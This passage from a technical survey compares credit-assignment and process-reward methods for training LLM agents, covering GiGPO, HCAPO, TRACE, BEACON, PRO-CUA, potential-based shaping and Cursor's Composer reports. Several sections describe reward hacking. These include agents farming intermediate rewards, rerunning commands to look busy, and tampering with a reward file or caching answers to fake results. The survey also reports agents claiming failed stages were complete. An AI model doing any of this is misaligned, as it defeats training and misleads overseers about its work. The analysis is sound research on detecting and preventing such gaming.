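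GACA's control runs are a fairer test. The best fixed weight gave a success rate of 93.1%, so adapting the weight added 3.8 points, or about five of the 128 tasks. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt reduced the success rate to 88.5%. Each figure comes from one training run, so it is hard to tell how much of the differences is due to chance.

### When no two attempts meet

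If only one attempt reaches a situation, there is nothing to compare, so GiGPO's step advantage is zero. If this is true of every step, the method becomes ordinary GRPO. This isn't much of a problem in ALFWorld, where over 65% of situations came up more than once. Early in training, some came up many times because the agent kept repeating invalid actions or going in circles. The problem is likely to be much worse in software work, because once two attempts have edited the same file differently, their later situations may never match exactly.

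For situations that occur only once, GACA falls back on comparing the step's discounted reward with those of all steps in all attempts at the task. But the discounted reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded and how close the step was to the end, so the fallback favors late steps whatever the agent did in them. Suppose each attempt takes 200 steps, half the attempts succeed, and no situation recurs. With GACA's ALFWorld settings and an average weight of 0.75, the last step of a successful attempt gets an advantage of about +4.9, while the first step gets almost exactly zero.

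Feng and colleagues suggest matching situations that are similar instead of identical. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, a method from Meta, do something close to this with actions. When an agent's context fills up, the agent writes a summary of its work so far and cites the earlier turns that produced critical evidence. Training then multiplies the attempt's advantage by a weight for each turn:

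advantage of a turn = weight of the turn × advantage of the attempt

An agent could claim credit for everything by citing every turn, so the weights also depend on its other attempts. Two searches count as the same turn if the documents they find overlap substantially. A cited turn in a successful attempt normally gets extra weight. It gets even more if the agent cites it in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones. It gets no extra weight if the agent also cites it in failed attempts. If the agent cites a turn in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones, the penalty for that turn can increase.

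On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that take many searches of a fixed document collection, Self-Credit reached 40.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 47.0% with a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 27.7% and 33.3% for GRPO. Training with summaries but equal credit gave 32.1% and 36.9%, so the summaries alone accounted for about a third of the smaller model's gain and a quarter of the larger one's. When Yin and colleagues replaced the agents' citations with random ones, accuracy fell to 32.5% and 38.6%, so the citations did contain useful information. The test had only 83 questions, so each question is worth 1.2 points.

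The same experiments count against exact matching. GiGPO beat GRPO with the 32-billion-parameter model (38.2% against 33.3%) but was slightly worse with the smaller one. On GAIA, a set of research questions, another small model scored 13.3% after training with GiGPO and 34.3% after GRPO. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that GiGPO scored about three points below GRPO on average across four search benchmarks, for both of the models trained. Both teams were testing GiGPO as a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it carefully. Still, these results show that GiGPO can do worse than GRPO, contrary to Feng and colleagues, who present GRPO's performance as a lower bound for GiGPO when situations rarely match.

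A few misleading matches between steps may be worse than having no matches. Two agents can reach the same page of search results after finding different information. If one has already found half the answer, its next click will look better than the other's, even if the clicks are equally good.

### Judging each step once the result is known

Another approach needs no second attempt for comparison. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, ask how probable each action looks once the result is known. Their method, HCAPO, is based on the hindsight ratio:

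hindsight ratio = P(action, given the situation and the result) / P(action, given the situation)

Suppose an agent opens a certain drawer in 20% of the attempts that reach the kitchen, and in 30% of those that reach the kitchen and later succeed. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. By Bayes' rule, this ratio also equals the chance of success after opening the drawer divided by the chance before. If the agent's chance of success in the kitchen was 40%, opening the drawer raised it to 60%. An action that doesn't change the chance of success has a ratio of 1.

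HCAPO multiplies the discounted final reward by this ratio, standardizes the result within the group, and adds it to GRPO's advantage. In a failed attempt the final reward is zero, so the product is zero whatever the ratio, and HCAPO can't pick out the good steps.

Nobody knows the true hindsight probabilities for a language model's actions, so HCAPO uses the model itself to estimate them. It adds the successful result to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to the action it took. This takes about 8% of training time because the model only scores existing text.

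HCAPO's approximation is doubtful because it divides by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the attempt. Tan and colleagues use this average as a stand-in for the action's probability when the result isn't known. An action can therefore get extra credit for being more probable than the attempt's other actions, even if knowing the result doesn't make it more probable.

Suppose an attempt has two actions of one token each. The first is obvious and has a probability of 0.95 whether or not the model knows the result. The second is a lucky idea, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 when the model knows that it worked. Dividing each action's probability with the result by its probability without it gives exact ratios of 1 and 4. HCAPO instead flattens the hindsight probabilities and divides them by their average, which reverses the order by giving 1.09 for the obvious action and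 0.91 for the lucky idea.

HCAPO limits the damage from such errors by keeping every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 and ignoring negative adjustments in successful attempts, but this also limits the benefit. With a discount of 5% per step, the difference between the lowest and highest possible ratios affects the reward about as much as eight steps of delay.

The model's misunderstandings also affect the scores. In ALFWorld tasks that involved cleaning an object, the model recognized the final cleaning action as useful but sometimes gave low scores to necessary earlier steps, such as walking to the right place or opening a container. Tan and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging each step's value with that of the next step. Success on ALFWorld rose from 91.4% to 96.9% with the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% with the smaller one. They also warn that small models may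 reason too poorly to assign credit precisely, and that a prompt containing the result is unlike what the model normally sees.

Without the averaging, HCAPO did about as well as GiGPO. The larger model scored 91.4% on ALFWorld with HCAPO and 90.8% with GiGPO. On WebShop it scored 73.8% with HCAPO. Tan and colleagues compare this with 72.8% for GiGPO, but Feng and colleagues also tested a version of GiGPO that scored 75.2%. An advantage of hindsight is that it doesn't need attempts to share situations, but situations recur so often in these two environments that they hardly test this.

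### Rewarding a step for making the answer more probable

If the developer knows the right answer, a language model can show how close the agent is to finding it. After each step, the developer gives the model the record so far and checks how much probability it assigns to the right answer. A step that raises this probability earns credit. AgentPRM's progress score also measures the change in a forecast, but AgentPRM has to train a model to make the forecasts.

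Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use the change in the log-probability. Their method, Delta-Belief-RL, adds this reward to the final result at each turn:

0.1 × log(probability after / probability before), or zero if the probability fell

TRACE, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, measures how much of the remaining gap a step closes:

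gap = 0.1 − log(probability of the answer)

credit = log(gap before / gap after)

For an answer of several tokens, TRACE averages their log-probabilities. Suppose an agent has to find a name that is one token long, and takes four steps:

| Step | Probability of the right name | Delta-Belief-RL reward | TRACE credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the event | 1% → 5% | 0.16 | +0.42 |
| Open a page that mentions the person | 5% → 50% | 0.23 | +1.36 |
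| Repeat the search | 50% → 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Open a misleading page | 50% → 20% | 0 | −0.77 |

TRACE's credits add up to 1.01, exactly what a single step from 1% to 20% would earn, so a detour can't increase the total. With Delta-Belief-RL it can, because an agent that recovered from 20% to 50% would earn another 0.09 for progress it had already made. Even so, ignoring the drops worked best in Auzina and colleagues' tests, because large negative rewards made training unstable.

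A search may return only a list of links, so the answer becomes probable only when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages each step's credit with that of the next two steps, giving later steps less weight. This raises the first search in the example from 0.42 to 0.62. TRACE then multiplies the credit by 0.2 and adds it to GRPO's advantage. If the attempt failed and its GRPO advantage was −0.58, the first search ends up at −0.45, so training still discourages the useful search, but less than before. If every attempt in the group failed, the GRPO advantage is zero and the search gets +0.12. This second effect may be the more valuable one on hard tasks, where most groups contain no success.

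Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, to answer search questions in up to 60 tool calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, the smaller model scored 35.6% with their method and 30.0% with GRPO, while the larger one scored 42.6% and 36.4%. Both also improved on three benchmarks that use the open web. The exact form of the credit seems to matter, since crediting the plain change in log-probability gave the smaller model only 32.4%. But most of these comparisons are based on single training runs.

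Auzina and colleagues trained smaller models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to play 20 Questions by asking a larger model up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. The 4-billion-parameter agent found 33.7% of the test words, compared with 24.4% after training on whole attempts. When it could ask 50 questions, its lead grew to 26 percentage points. It also did better at tasks it hadn't trained on, including a simulated customer service job. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent improved too, from 16.5% to 24.8%, but the probability it gave the right word rose no faster during a game than before training, which leaves some doubt about why the method works.

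Giving the extra reward too much weight can hurt training. Delta-Belief-RL's training collapsed when the weight was 0.5 instead of 0.1, and TRACE's score fell when Tao and colleagues gave step credit too much weight. Delta-Belief-RL measures probabilities with the model being trained, so the measure changes as the agent learns. TRACE uses a frozen copy of the starting model.

Both methods need a known answer, so neither can be used on a new research question. Both teams tested their methods on short answers with one correct form, such as a name or a secret word. A bug can have many correct fixes, and the probability of one particular 200-line patch would depend heavily on variable names and formatting. An agent close to a different but equally good fix would get little credit. Auzina and colleagues similarly note that when a task has several solutions, rewarding progress toward one reference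 solution may make the agent's work less varied.

### Ten steps at a time

The step limits in these experiments range from a few turns to about 60.

| Method | Training tasks | Largest model trained | Length of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, GACA | Household tasks, shopping | 7 billion | At most 50 and 15 steps |
| HCAPO | The same, plus short search questions | 7 billion | At most 50, 15 and 4 steps |
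| Delta-Belief-RL | 20 Questions | 4 billion | At most 20 turns |
| TRACE | Search questions | 30 billion | At most 60 tool calls |
| Self-Credit | Search questions | 32 billion | About 39 turns on average (BrowseComp-Plus) |

Most attempts in the household and shopping tasks are far shorter than the limits. GACA's trained agent took about ten steps per ALFWorld attempt, and HCAPO's took about six on WebShop. In GACA's timings, a whole batch of ALFWorld attempts finished in a little over five minutes, so no attempt took longer than that. An eight-hour attempt would last about 90 times as long as the whole batch.

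The search experiments come closer to real agent work in number of turns. The 64-turn average that Zhang cites for one set-up on SWE-bench isn't much more than Self-Credit's 39. But a search turn mostly gathers information, and a bad one can usually be ignored, whereas a software agent's turn changes the files that all later turns depend on. Yin and colleagues assume that an attempt's turns contribute independently to the result, which is much harder to defend for a program than for a list of searches.

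The discount would also have to change for longer tasks. At 5% per step, an action 100 steps before the end gets 0.6% of the final reward. GiGPO, GACA and HCAPO all use discounted rewards, so at this rate their step credit would carry almost no information about the first hours of a day's work. A discount factor closer to 1 would fix that, but it would also shrink the small delay penalty that separated the wrong click from the right one in the shopping example.

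### Checking credit against restarts

A higher success rate after training doesn't prove that a method credited the right steps. Zhang declines to rank the published methods because their experiments differ too much. In the comparisons above, for example, the HCAPO and GACA papers copied their GiGPO results from other papers. GiGPO's score on ALFWorld varies by almost seven points between implementations, which is more than the gap between most of these methods.

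The log of an attempt may not contain the information needed to assign credit. Zhang proves this with a small example, illustrated here with a server. An agent restarts the server in half of its attempts, exactly those in which the server has a fault that the log doesn't show. Every attempt succeeds. The restarts may have been necessary when the fault was present and would have been harmless otherwise. Or the fault may have been harmless, and a restart would have broken a healthy server. Compared with never restarting, always restarting would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lower it by 50 in the second. The logs are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the logs can determine whether restarting deserves credit or blame.

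Restarting attempts from just before a step, as Zhang's definition of credit requires, avoids this problem. GACA's developers did this for 64 situations in ALFWorld, with 1,024 continuations, to test whether the agent's choice matters more at surprising steps, to which GACA gives more step-level credit. The agent's actions varied more at those steps, but the choice of action had no clearly larger effect on the final reward than at less surprising steps. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out a difference in either direction. GACA's gain over fixed weights may be real, but this test doesn't support the explanation for it.

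For software tasks that run entirely inside a virtual machine, developers could save the machine's state and do the same. The computation required grows quickly with the length of the task. Comparing two actions at each of 20 steps, with ten continuations per action, takes 400 continuations. If each one runs for three hours, the total is 1,200 agent-hours. Even then, with a success rate near 50%, the estimated effect of each step would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

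## Rewarding partial progress

Developers can also reward an agent for progress during an attempt, instead of dividing up credit for the final result afterward. These process rewards should help most on long tasks, where every attempt in a group may fail. According to Du and colleagues' theory, process rewards are also preferable when the evaluator can give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

An agent rewarded for partial progress can learn to earn the intermediate rewards instead of finishing the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a classic case from a boat-racing game, where an agent earned rewards for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

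### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, which usually stands for progress so far. The bonus for a step is

bonus = γ × Φ(situation after the step) − Φ(situation before it)

where γ is the discount per step. Take a task with four milestones, no discount (γ = 1), and a potential of 0.25 for each milestone that is currently complete. The agent reaches the second milestone, accidentally undoes it, and has to reach it again. The last column shows a plain bonus of 0.25 every time the agent reaches a milestone.

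| Event | Potential afterward | Shaping bonus | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches milestone 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Reaches milestone 2 | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Undoes milestone 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Reaches milestone 2 again | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Reaches milestone 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Reaches milestone 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Episode ends | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | +1.25 |

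With the plain bonus, the agent earns an extra 0.25 each time it undoes and redoes a milestone, and ten rounds earn more than completing the task once, whereas shaping gives no net reward for a round. The potential also has to return to zero when the episode ends, whatever the agent achieved. Otherwise, attempts that end with more milestones would keep a larger total bonus, and this could change which policy is best.

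Ng and colleagues proved that shaping bonuses never change which policy is best, and that no other kind of added bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless the developer knows more about the environment.

The theorem holds for any potential, even a bad one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses this to make an AI judge safer, since judges are often wrong. The judge scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1, and the score serves as the potential, so even a very wrong score leaves the best policy unchanged. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach that policy. Developers can usually run only a few hundred updates, and wrong scores can still slow learning or push the agent in a bad direction during that time.

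*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that exact shaping is rarely practical because nobody knows the true potentials. But the guarantee doesn't require a true potential, so the difficulty is in finding a helpful one. The ideal potential is the agent's actual chance of success from each situation, which a value critic estimates.

A more serious limitation is that shaping doesn't help agents trained with GRPO, which compares the total rewards of whole attempts. The bonuses in every attempt add up to the same number, so a failed attempt that reached three milestones gets the same total as one that reached none. Shaping can help only if the training method gives each step its own reward.

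### Letting failed attempts keep their credit

*Tev* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee so that failed attempts can have different totals. When the episode ends, the agent keeps the potential it has reached. The potential equals 1 only if the attempt passes the final check, so any pass scores higher than any failure. *Tev* uses this potential rather than a count of passed tests because a count covers only what the final tests examine and doesn't account for the agent undoing earlier progress.

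An agent can still settle for easy subgoals even if every pass earns more than every failure. Suppose one policy always completes three of four milestones and stops, while another passes 30% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. At 0.25 per milestone, the first policy averages 0.75 and the second 0.30, so training favors the one that never completes the task. Multiplying the credit for failures by 0.15 would lower the first policy's average to 0.11 and put the second ahead. Behavioral Self-Rewarding, which ranks failed attempts by how close they came to a fix, also limits its bonus to 0.15.

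*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a similar point about giving each milestone bonus only once. This stops the agent from collecting a bonus repeatedly, but it can still change which attempts training favors. Bonuses for every step are riskier because they can reward the agent for delaying completion. If each acceptable step earns 0.01 and success earns 1, then 200 extra acceptable steps earn 2, twice the reward for completing the task.

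### Comparing attempts milestone by milestone

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026, published at the machine learning conference ICML) presents BEACON, a method that combines milestone rewards with GRPO. A program detects the milestones from the environment's responses, so BEACON needs no reward model or AI judge. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, a milestone is a change such as picking up or heating an object. In WebShop, the simulated shop, it is a move to a page closer to the right product.

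BEACON turns an attempt into advantages as follows:

1. It cuts the attempt after every milestone. An attempt that reaches three milestones and then fails has four segments, the last of which is unfinished.
2. Every step in a finished segment gets a reward, which shrinks by 5% for each step between it and the milestone. Steps in an unfinished segment get nothing.
3. It subtracts the average reward per step in that segment, taken over all the attempts that reached the same milestone. This gives the segment advantage.
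4. It adds the segment advantage to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt.

Suppose a milestone is worth 1, and one attempt reaches it in two steps while another takes ten. Their average rewards per step are 0.975 and 0.80, so the baseline is about 0.89. The quick attempt's steps get segment advantages of +0.06 and +0.11. The slow attempt's first step gets −0.26 and its last gets +0.11. These advantages don't change if an attempt fails later, so BEACON can give credit for a good start.

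The segment advantage mainly favors reaching a milestone quickly, because it excludes attempts that never reached the milestone. It also gives late steps more credit than early ones, regardless of what the agent did in them. If only one attempt reached a milestone and it took 200 steps, the segment advantage would discourage the first 155 steps and encourage the last 45. Longer tasks would need a slower decay or more closely spaced milestones.

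The table shows success rates for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. ScienceWorld is a text environment for simple science experiments. Episodes could last at most 30 steps in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and 15 in WebShop.

| Tasks | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, short tasks | 76.7% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| ALFWorld, long tasks | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
| ALFWorld, all tasks | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |
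| WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |

BEACON's lead over GRPO is largest on ALFWorld's long tasks, but a task counts as long if its shortest solution takes more than seven steps. The scores for long tasks are also identical to those for one task type, finding and picking up two objects. These results are weak evidence that the lead would keep growing over hundreds of steps.

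The differences are also less certain than they look. Each result comes from one random seed. With a larger model, the GRPO scores on ALFWorld and WebShop (77.6% and 66.1%) exactly match those Feng and colleagues published, so they may be copies instead of new runs.

One of BEACON's experiments gives an idea of how uncertain the scores are. When every step in a finished segment gets the same reward, the published formula makes every segment advantage zero, so the method reduces to ordinary GRPO. This version scored 71.8% on ALFWorld and 64.1% on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. If the code follows the formula, the seven-point gap on WebShop must come from chance or differences in the set-up.

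Still, the milestones themselves seem to matter. Cutting attempts at random points gave 74.2% on ALFWorld, while hiding half of the real milestones gave 82.8%.

The strongest evidence for the objection about easy subgoals comes from an ablation that removed GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt. When the agent was trained with only the segment advantage, its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, far below GRPO alone. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent can learn to reach milestones in ways that later make the task fail. On WebShop, the success rate fell only to 67.9%, probably because reaching the right page there is nearly always real progress.

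BEACON also assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly affects what follows. That is reasonable when the milestone is holding a cup, but less so for software, where two programs can pass the same tests even though one has a design that makes the next feature much harder to add.

### Marking each action as acceptable or not

On many computer tasks, a program can't detect milestones. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI model to judge individual actions. The agent first attempts 256 tasks on live websites, with a limit of 20 steps each. The researchers save the situations it encounters, but only from attempts in which it gave an answer before the limit, whether or not the answer was right.

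For each saved situation, the agent then proposes several actions. The judge receives the instruction, the earlier actions, and a screenshot showing where a proposed click would land. It marks each action as acceptable or not, and GRPO compares the actions proposed in the same situation. The agent never carries out these proposals, so training doesn't wait for web pages to load, but the judge has to predict what each action would do without seeing the result. The full cycle runs ten times.

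He and colleagues compared this with two methods that learn only from successful attempts. One imitates those attempts, and the other uses a rule that accepts an action only if it matches what the agent did in a successful attempt. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each test attempt succeeded.

| Agent and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
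| Imitation | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Matching rule | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| Imitation | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| Matching rule | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| PRO-CUA | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

PRO-CUA did best in five of the six comparisons. Most of its gain on WebVoyager seems to come from using failed attempts. When the smaller agent trained only on situations from successful attempts, it scored 34.7% with the matching rule and 36.6% or 36.8% with an AI judge, depending on the judge. Adding situations from failed attempts raised the score further, to 42.4%.

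He and colleagues argue that a judge's mistakes do less harm in training than when the judge is used to choose actions at run time. If an agent proposes five actions and executes the one the judge rates highest, one mistake can ruin the attempt. In training, each rating is one of many, so random mistakes tend to average out.

The evidence comes from comparing a strict judge with a lenient one. GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposed actions and Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%, yet the resulting agents performed almost identically. This shows that strictness matters little, as expected when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The comparison doesn't test the argument directly, which would require using the same judge both in training and at run time.

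The argument also covers only random mistakes. If a judge always approves of opening one more page of search results, using it at run time will sometimes lead the agent to open an unnecessary page, but training on the judge's scores will make the agent propose that action more and more often.

### Looking busy

An agent can learn to look busy if a judge rewards activity. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) considers a judge that checks whether an agent repeatedly tried to fix a problem and tested the result. The agent can satisfy this judge by running the same test command several times. To prevent this, a program checks each step for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks, and gives the step −1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. Since the program never gives a positive reward, the agent can't use it to offset bad work elsewhere.

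Adding up step rewards makes the problem worse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites research that identified this as a main cause of reward hacking with process reward models, and found that valuing each step by the lowest reward from that step onward greatly reduced it. Suppose three steps score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 1.8. Two pointless steps that score 0.5 each would raise the total to 2.8, but the lowest score would still be 0.2. However, one mistaken low score can determine the value of every step before it.

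PRO-CUA doesn't add up the marks it gives each step, so an agent can't earn a higher total by padding an attempt with extra steps. But it doesn't check whether a series of acceptable actions made progress on the task. An agent that carefully investigates the wrong part of a program could get good marks at every step.

### Judging an action by its subgoal

In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge actions after the attempt has ended, when the judge can see what each action led to. They object to milestones fixed in advance because an agent that takes a different but valid route may get no credit. In their method, an AI model divides each finished attempt into groups of consecutive actions that served the same subgoal.

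The model then labels each action by whether it worked and how much it helped the subgoal. A fixed table converts the labels into a score. For example, a completed action gets 0.8 if it was useful and efficient, but only 0.2 if it was redundant. The model also scores how much each group contributed to the whole task, and revises those scores after reviewing all the groups together. The final formula is

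process reward = score of the action × score of its group

An agent earns little reward for doing irrelevant work well. Suppose it formats a spreadsheet column neatly, but the user never asked for that. The action might score 0.8 for its subgoal, while its group scores 0.2 for the task. Multiplying the two scores gives a reward of 0.16.

On CUARewardBench, a set of good and bad computer actions labeled by people, the method was right 81.3% of the time. The same model scored 67.3% and 70.8% with two standard prompts, and GPT-5 scored up to 77.7%. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them reduced accuracy to 76.9% and the share of bad actions caught from 73.9% to 53.5%. Some of that drop may come from the cut-off for calling an action good, since multiplying scores between 0 and 1 is stricter than averaging them.

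Results were less encouraging on a second benchmark, which labels every step. The method found 57.2% of the bad steps, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were bad. Used as a reward, it would penalize many good steps.

Even so, it helped in training. Shang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter agent on three desktop applications from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks with programmed checks. They standardized the process rewards across all steps of eight attempts, halved them and added them to GRPO's advantage. Averaged over three runs, success rose from 22.6% before training to 30.4% with GRPO alone and 34.5% with the process rewards added. Using process rewards from SeekJudge, an earlier step judge, instead gave 31.4%. Attempts could last at most 30 steps, and the test tasks came from the same three applications as the training tasks.

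The division into groups depends on the agent's own explanations of what it is doing. Also showing the model screenshots made accuracy slightly worse. During longer training, an agent might learn to describe useless actions as part of an important subgoal. The later scoring checks screenshots, which should catch some of these misleading descriptions.

### What people see in a partly finished task

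In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label progress in much longer attempts. NVIDIA's September benchmark has 305 computer tasks with 2,814 subgoals and 67,264 human labels. The agent has to complete the subgoals in order. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

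Labeling took 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 hours in total. Each training update in Behavioral Self-Rewarding covered 64 tasks, so fewer than five updates of that size would use up all 305 tasks.

The effort did produce consistent labels. Two independent annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.94 on whether a step completed a subgoal and 0.87 on whether it made progress. In LongRCA Bench, kappa for finding the step that caused a failure would be about 0.4. Judging a step against a stated subgoal is much easier than searching a whole attempt for the decisive mistake.

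AI judges can take over part of this work. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether an attempt had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a second person. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250. The model was much worse at deciding whether a single step made progress, scoring 74.7 on a measure of accuracy where people scored 94.1. This suggests that developers who use AI judges should reward finished subgoals instead of individual steps.

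Scores for subgoals reveal differences that final success hides. The table shows results for five of the agents, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 67.9% | 8.1 |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 |
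| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.2% | 29.0% | 5.5 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of tasks, but Sol missed half as many subgoals, so its failed attempts must usually have gotten further. The subgoal scores may be biased, though, because the judge and the three highest-scoring agents all belong to the GPT-5.6 family.

The labels also reveal wasted effort. In one case, Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. A reward based only on the final outcome would encourage such steps whenever the attempt succeeded. Opus 5 also spent an average of 9.5 steps on each impossible subgoal before giving up, compared with 39.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.

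Wang and colleagues used the labels only for evaluation and left training to future work, so it is still unknown whether an agent trained on these subgoals would complete more tasks or just more of the easy early subgoals.

### Stages that recheck earlier work

Software projects allow a more reliable measure of partial progress, because each stage can have its own tests. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 69 projects with 574 stages in total. Each stage (a "step" in the paper) is a full engineering request with a time limit of two to four hours. Agents get 10 to 60 hours for a whole project, far more than in any of the training experiments above.

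In one project, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. Each stage starts with the agent's code from the previous stage. Hidden tests check the new features, and in most projects they also recheck behavior from earlier stages. If the agent breaks something that used to work, it generally fails the current stage. When a new Lua version deliberately changes a behavior, the tests expect the new result.

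These tests block several ways of earning easy credit. The agent can't collect a stage's reward twice by undoing and redoing the work, because the benchmark grades each stage once. It also can't earn credit by leaving the code unchanged, because the previous stage's code fails the new tests.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of stages but only 18.5% of whole projects. On 68% of the projects, all four of its attempts failed, so rewarding only whole projects would have given GRPO nothing to learn from in those groups. Rewarding stages could have distinguished many of the attempts.

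Agents may still earn few stage rewards after an early failure. Across nine models, agents passed 70.2% of stages that followed a pass and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Part of this difference arises because passes are more common on easier projects and with stronger models, but broken code also carries over into later stages. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet tested agents that are given correct code from the previous stage, which would separate the two explanations.

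The results also show why a judge shouldn't rely on an agent's account of its progress. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Agents failed 57% of the stages for which they gave such a report, compared with 65% of all stages. Lack of time rarely caused failure, since only 12% of failed stages ran to within five minutes of the limit.

*Multi-step SWE* is a benchmark, and its developers haven't used its stages to train an agent. Anyone who did would have to protect every stage's tests from reward hacking. The developers attacked their own tests while building the benchmark and found many weaknesses. In one attack, a background process changed the file that recorded the reward. In another, a program stored its earlier answers and appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times faster for the reference solution.

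## Reports from coding products and large training runs

Companies that sell coding agents train them at a scale few research groups can afford, and they can see what users do with them. But a company usually changes many things between models, publishes the combined result, and withholds whatever would help a competitor. Its report is good evidence that a method can run in a large system, and good evidence of failures, which a company has little reason to invent. It is weak evidence that any single method caused an improvement, unless the company also trained a model without that method.

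### One reward for a chain of summaries

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent and trains the Composer models that run the agent. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple way of rewarding long episodes. When an attempt no longer fits in the model's context, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary, several times if the task is hard. The final reward then applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out a crucial detail and the attempt fails, training discourages that summary, along with everything else in the attempt.

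Cursor trains Composer 2 on groups of attempts at the same task, as in GRPO, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that would magnify small differences in behavior when every attempt is correct.

Those differences matter because Cursor also rewards behavior. It rewards coding style and communication, and penalizes habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The developers added more of these rewards when new habits appeared during training, such as leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments.

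A further penalty discourages wasted effort:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k × (1 − q))

Here x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, the penalty is x / (1 + x). The first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty and the eleventh adds 0.008, so the agent has a strong incentive to finish easy tasks quickly but almost none to cut long tasks short.

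Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both improved during training. It scored 61.3 on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Giving every step the same credit can therefore produce a commercially useful agent, though dividing credit more finely might have worked better.

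### A hint at the faulty turn

By May 2026, Cursor was treating credit assignment as a growing problem. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training episodes hundreds of thousands of tokens long and a method for correcting individual turns within them.

An agent might call a tool that doesn't exist, get the error "Tool not found", then make hundreds of valid calls and finish the task. The bad call hardly affects the final reward. If the attempt beats its group's average, training makes the bad call more likely.

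To correct it, Cursor inserts a short hint into the context at that turn, such as a reminder that lists the available tools. The same model then computes its probabilities again with the hint in view. The numbers here are invented:

| Next call | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The missing tool | 60% | 2% |
| A suitable tool that exists | 30% | 85% |
| Other tools that exist | 10% | 13% |

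The model with the hint acts as the teacher, and the model without it as the student. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, for that turn only. The loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the form that developers commonly use for this kind of training, it is

loss = sum over the options of (student's probability × log(student's probability / teacher's probability))

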